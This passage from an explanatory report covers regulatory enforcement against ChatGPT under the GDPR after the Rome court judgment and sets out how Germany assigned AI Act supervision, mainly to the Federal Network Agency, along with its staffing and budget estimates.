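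The Garante had argued that this applied only to continuing infringements, and that OpenAI had completed these before February 2024. The judge replied that the EDPB had described its opinion as "mainly" concerning continuing infringements, which did not exclude others. She added that nobody should have to judge the merits of a case to find out who is competent to decide it. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, finds her reasoning on competence unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap for the launch period. As of early December 2026, no ruling on an appeal is publicly known.

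The fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe on ChatGPT's launch. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, a representative of another authority announced shortly after the Garante's fine that its own decision was ready and would appear "imminently", but none had appeared by March 2026. That month, a Luxembourg court annulled the 746-million-euro fine against Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules, but found that the authority that imposed the fine had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

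The Rome judgment makes a German decision in the German cases seem less likely. In 2023 Loschelder had expected the cases to continue even after a move to Ireland, because they also concerned past conduct. The Garante lost with a similar argument. A judge in Rome cannot bind German courts, but she noted that other authorities, which she did not name, had already sent their files on OpenAI to Dublin.

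If an authority outside Ireland wants to act on its own against ChatGPT across its territory, its main remaining tool is a temporary emergency order, much like the one Brink criticised in 2023.

### Expertise, staff and law

Missing expertise explains only part of the delay. The Italian findings depended mostly on when OpenAI had written down its legal basis, what its privacy policy contained, and whom it had told about the breach. Technical knowledge matters far more for assessing accuracy and what a model retains of its training data, and the authorities made slow progress on those subjects. In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT gave out false personal data. The complaint has been with a DPC unit since January 2025, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists it as pending.

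The authorities have not said how many people worked on ChatGPT, so it is harder to tell whether more staff would have helped. The German offices saved effort by sharing one questionnaire. Brink's former office had only just received its first two AI staff positions when the Garante acted.

The law's role is much better documented. Until February 2024 every national authority could investigate OpenAI, but the authorities had no agreed position on training data. By the time they had one, the cases were moving to Ireland. Speed also mattered. The Garante had OpenAI's second set of answers on 20 November 2023 and, on the Rome court's reasoning, could have kept its case by deciding within the next twelve weeks. It took almost a year, which was still quick for a GDPR case against a large technology firm.

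Brink is not known to have commented on these delays or the Rome judgment in any later interview, though he may have done so on his podcast, which appears about every nine days.

ChatGPT is now supervised mainly from Dublin. In September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) reported a significant increase in its AI-related work between 2021 and 2025. On 4 December, in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), it said it had spent recent weeks in talks with global technology companies about AI agents and model training.

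The open letter's 2023 question about how OpenAI would finance ChatGPT has since become pressing. That November, OpenAI told the Garante that it used no personal data for profiling or advertising. Stiftung Datenschutz's *DatenschutzWoche vom 05. Oktober 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI is planning personalised adverts in the EU, based on profiles drawn from people's chats and device data, for users of the free version and the ChatGPT Go plan who consent. The authorities in Lower Saxony and Hamburg have published guidance on these adverts.

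## Who supervises AI in Germany under the AI Act, and with what resources

The AI Act creates a second set of supervisors for AI companies alongside the data protection authorities. Germany settled who they are in July 2026. Brink is not known to have commented on this arrangement, though he has kept working on AI. According to Härting's podcast notes, he wrote a book on AI with the artist Florian Mehnert, and in an episode of Follow the Rechtsstaat the two hosts discussed the power of large American technology firms in AI. Any assessment of how far the AI Act addresses the faults he named in 2021 is an inference from the law, not his own view.

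### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act places most duties on the provider, the firm that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring, policing and asylum decisions. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it.

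The tool that ranked job applicants for the invented engineering firm near Stuttgart would be a high-risk system. A market surveillance authority could demand the documentation directly from the supplier and make it correct the tool for every customer in the EU. For AI systems like this one, the Act therefore closes most of the gap that Brink called a design flaw of the GDPR. But the Act does not cover ordinary software, and a market surveillance authority does not rule on whether a company may use someone's personal data. The state data protection authorities still want the law to hold manufacturers accountable for data protection, a demand they adopted unanimously on 18 June 2026 in *Stuttgarter Impulse zur Modernisierung des Datenschutzes* (Datenschutzaufsichtsbehörden der Länder, 2026).

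The AI Act does give data protection authorities one useful tool. Under Article 77, authorities that protect fundamental rights can request the documentation of many high-risk systems if they need it for their own work, as Schmidl explained for the Austrian data protection authority in *Herausforderungen für DSB durch KI-VO und Datenregulierung*. The office in Stuttgart could then read the documentation the supplier wrote for regulators, which should be more informative than marketing material.

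Brink's complaint about unwilling lead authorities applies less to the AI Act, which has no lead authority for AI systems in general. Each country's market surveillance authority can act against a system on its own market, wherever the provider has its headquarters. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are an exception. Only the European Commission supervises their providers, through its AI Office. The office can also supervise a system that a company builds on its own model. No single country can delay these cases, but if the AI Office lacks staff or determination, no national authority can take its place.

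Article 70 of the AI Act requires authorities to have adequate technology, money and staff, including enough people who know AI, data law and product safety law, according to *Frist zur Benennung von KI-Aufsicht abgelaufen* (2025), a press release from Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI). The article is more specific about expertise than Article 52(4) of the GDPR, but it doesn't set a minimum number of staff either. Governments must also report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' resources, which should at least make a shortage visible.

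Article 74(8) covers law enforcement, migration and border control, courts and elections, the areas where AI can do most harm to people's rights. For these areas, a country must appoint either its data protection authorities or another authority that meets the same conditions of independence, and Germany chose the second option.

### The Federal Network Agency and the others

The German law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, was published in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). It is dated 22 July 2026 and took effect on 29 July, almost a year after the EU's deadline for naming authorities. *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (Pappelbaum, 2026) reported that an attempt to send it to the mediation committee, where the two chambers of parliament negotiate over disputed bills, had failed earlier that month.

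The law makes the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) the central authority, with a long list of exceptions. The agency also regulates telecoms, energy, post and rail.

| AI systems | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| All systems without a special rule | Federal Network Agency |
| Systems in products under existing EU safety law, such as toys and medical devices | The authority that already checks those products |
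| Systems that banks, insurers and similar firms use in their financial business | Mostly BaFin, the federal financial regulator |
| High-risk systems for policing, migration, courts and elections | An independent chamber inside the Federal Network Agency |
| Any system that a state's own public bodies use, including its police | An authority chosen under that state's law |
| Systems that media companies use for journalism or advertising | An authority chosen under state law |

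The chamber does not supervise much of the police use of AI, because state bodies are exempt and most police officers in Germany work for the states. It does supervise the systems of the Federal Police and the federal migration office. If the police in Baden-Württemberg use facial recognition, the state decides who supervises them, and it could choose its data protection commissioner. When a private company sells such a system to a state police force, the wording suggests that the chamber supervises the seller and the state authority supervises the police.

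The chamber consists of the president of the Federal Network Agency, who chairs it, and the agency's two vice-presidents. It decides by majority and may not take instructions from anyone. It must report every year to the Bundestag, the federal parliament.

Under a special rule, the agency needs the finance ministry's consent before it can enforce the AI Act against a federal tax authority it suspects of breaking the law. If they can't agree by the agency's deadline, the case passes to the ministry, which then supervises its own administration. No authority can fine a public body, so the agency lacks the threat of fines that Brink relied on with companies.

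Authorities have considerable powers over companies. They can inspect AI systems, obtain samples and take them apart to see how they work. They can do some of this remotely, through a programming interface, and bring in outsiders for technical steps. For high-risk systems, this is a better way to learn about a product than the questionnaires German authorities sent to OpenAI in 2023. The German law's penalty for withholding documents is at most 50,000 euros, a negligible sum for a large provider. But the AI Act allows fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for most breaches of a provider's duties, and an authority can also take a system off the market.

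### What the money covers

The cost estimates come from the government's bill of February 2026, published as Bundesregierung's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

| Amount per year | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 3.678 million euros | Direct staff costs for 33.2 specialist posts at the Federal Network Agency |
| 13.5 million euros | The agency's total costs for the AI Act in each year from 2026 to 2028, including overheads, IT and a programme in which companies can try out AI under supervision |
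| 15.9 million euros | The estimated cost to all federal bodies of carrying out the law, of which the agency accounts for about 10.3 million |
| 33.1 million euros | The same estimate for the states and municipalities, including 26.1 million for market surveillance |

The first amount is part of the second, and the third covers the agency again, calculated by a different method. Only the last two can be added together, for a total of 49 million euros a year for the whole country.

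The agency would have 43 posts in total, including 9.8 support posts. That is about two thirds of the full-time positions at Brink's former office, which covers a single state. The comparison is a little unfair to the government, because other authorities share the work on AI and the agency can also buy in help. But only some of the 43 posts are for checking products. At 1,600 hours a year per post, the working hours in the bill amount to about 18 posts for market surveillance and about six for complaints. By the same calculation, BaFin would need about 20 for market surveillance in finance alone. The states together would need about 170, which the government extrapolated from the states that already do about three quarters of all state market surveillance.

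The smaller shares of federal posts would go to bodies that support the supervisors. The federal IT security office would get 13 posts, and a technical centre for the security agencies would get eight. The federal data protection commissioner would get 4.6 posts to work with the Federal Network Agency on shared guidance and difficult cases.

The government wrote that some authorities had struggled to estimate their needs because they had no comparable work to go by, and that it might have to adjust the posts later. The law contains no budget. Ministries are supposed to find the posts and money within their own budgets and settle the details in the yearly budget negotiations.

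According to the Bundesregierung, the agency will also need money for outside experts at first, because public employees often know a lot about AI in general but lack specialist knowledge of particular areas. A new centre at the agency, with the equivalent of four posts, will advise the other authorities on complex cases. Pooling specialists makes sense when they are scarce, but the centre's small staff will have to serve authorities for everything from toys to medical devices.

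Companies that want to test high-risk systems on real people before selling them must submit a test plan to the market surveillance authority. If they hear nothing within 30 days, the plan counts as approved. The bill allows the agency about six posts for this work. If a staff shortage led to a backlog like the one Brink's staff had in 2019, some tests could go ahead before anyone had read the plan.

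The government must evaluate the new structure by January 2028 and again by July 2029. In the second evaluation, it must consider whether the authorities themselves think they have enough money, technology and staff.

### Rights experts or product inspectors

The government considered having the federal data protection commissioner supervise the sensitive areas but decided against it, partly because several authorities might interpret the AI Act differently and leave companies unsure whom to ask. It also argued that data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience with product regulation. Finally, it did not want authorities competing for scarce AI specialists.

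Companies largely supported the choice of the Federal Network Agency. Kilian (2026) welcomed it in a statement to the Bundestag from a business perspective, arguing that effective enforcement needs equally close supervision everywhere. The digital industry association Bitkom also approved in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026). Its members had some reason to be wary of the alternative, Germany's data protection authorities. Bitkom (2025) had complained that these authorities interpret the law in many different ways and take a long time to agree.

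A 2024 study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung by the legal scholars Mario Martini and Jonas Botta also supported the government's doubts. They found that the federal commissioner looked like a promising candidate at first, but state commissioners would still have handled data protection at most private companies, so a firm would have had two supervisors anyway. They also warned of a possible conflict of interest if data protection authorities took on AI supervision.

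In a joint statement published by the Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit (2025), the state data protection authorities said that neither they nor the Federal Network Agency needed all the powers, but they wanted powers over the sensitive areas. Berlin's commissioner, Meike Kamp, called the protection of fundamental rights "not a flaw but a democratic necessity". The authorities already supervise how the police handle personal data, and the Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of the federal and state authorities, objected that a new chamber would duplicate existing structures. A statement from Hamburg added that most other EU countries involve their data protection authorities more closely, and that Germany was risking infringement proceedings.

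Some supervision will be duplicated because data protection law applies alongside the AI Act and the authorities keep all their powers, as BfDI (2026), the federal data protection commissioner, reminded the Bundestag. If the Federal Police buy a facial recognition system, the chamber will examine it as a product and the federal commissioner will examine what happens to people's data. Both will need staff who understand the same software. The government's point about scarce specialists is therefore also an argument against its solution, at least in this area. The point is more convincing for ordinary companies, where 16 state data protection authorities would each have had to build up a team.

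Whether Germany was allowed to pass over the data protection authorities is a separate legal question. In Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, the law professor Philipp Hacker approved of pooling expertise at the agency but said the AI Act assigns the sensitive areas to data protection authorities. The Datenschutzkonferenz reached a similar conclusion from an explanatory passage in the Act, which refers to powers that the supervisors "were" given under an earlier EU directive on police data. Only the data protection authorities had received such powers, so in its view the passage must mean them.

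The tense of a verb is weak support for that argument, since Article 74(8) expressly permits another authority. The chamber's independence looks more open to challenge. The directive requires a supervisor to have its own staff and a separate public budget, but the chamber borrows its staff from the Federal Network Agency and the law gives it no budget of its own. Those employees answer only to the chamber while they work for it, but its three members also run the agency, whose other AI work the digital ministry supervises. If the agency runs short of people, the same three will have to decide whether the chamber or the rest of the agency goes without. The chamber will test Brink's view that independence depends on adequate resources.

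### Reforming the data protection authorities

Under the law, the new supervisors must involve the data protection authorities whenever a case touches on data protection, and the Federal Network Agency must send them any complaints that also concern them. Germany has 18 of these authorities, including two in Bavaria. A federal law cannot give the state offices more staff. The state parliament would have to pay for any new posts at the Stuttgart office.

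The 18 authorities coordinate through the Datenschutzkonferenz, which works largely without a legal basis. *10 Vorschläge zur Modernisierung der Datenschutzaufsicht* (2026), from Hesse's commissioner (HBDI), proposes writing the conference into federal law with clear responsibilities and procedures. The authorities would keep their regional offices, and binding coordination is meant to bring them to a common interpretation. This would answer part of Bitkom's criticism without a central authority, and is close to the common understanding that Brink demanded in 2021. The Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, has put forward its own bill to reform the system, according to Stiftung Datenschutz's *DatenschutzWoche vom 7. September 2026* (2026).

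In an episode of Follow the Rechtsstaat, Brink and Härting discussed another plan, a Hamburg initiative built on a "one for all" approach. Any such reform would help AI supervision by letting the Federal Network Agency ask one data protection authority a question and rely on the other 17 to accept the answer.
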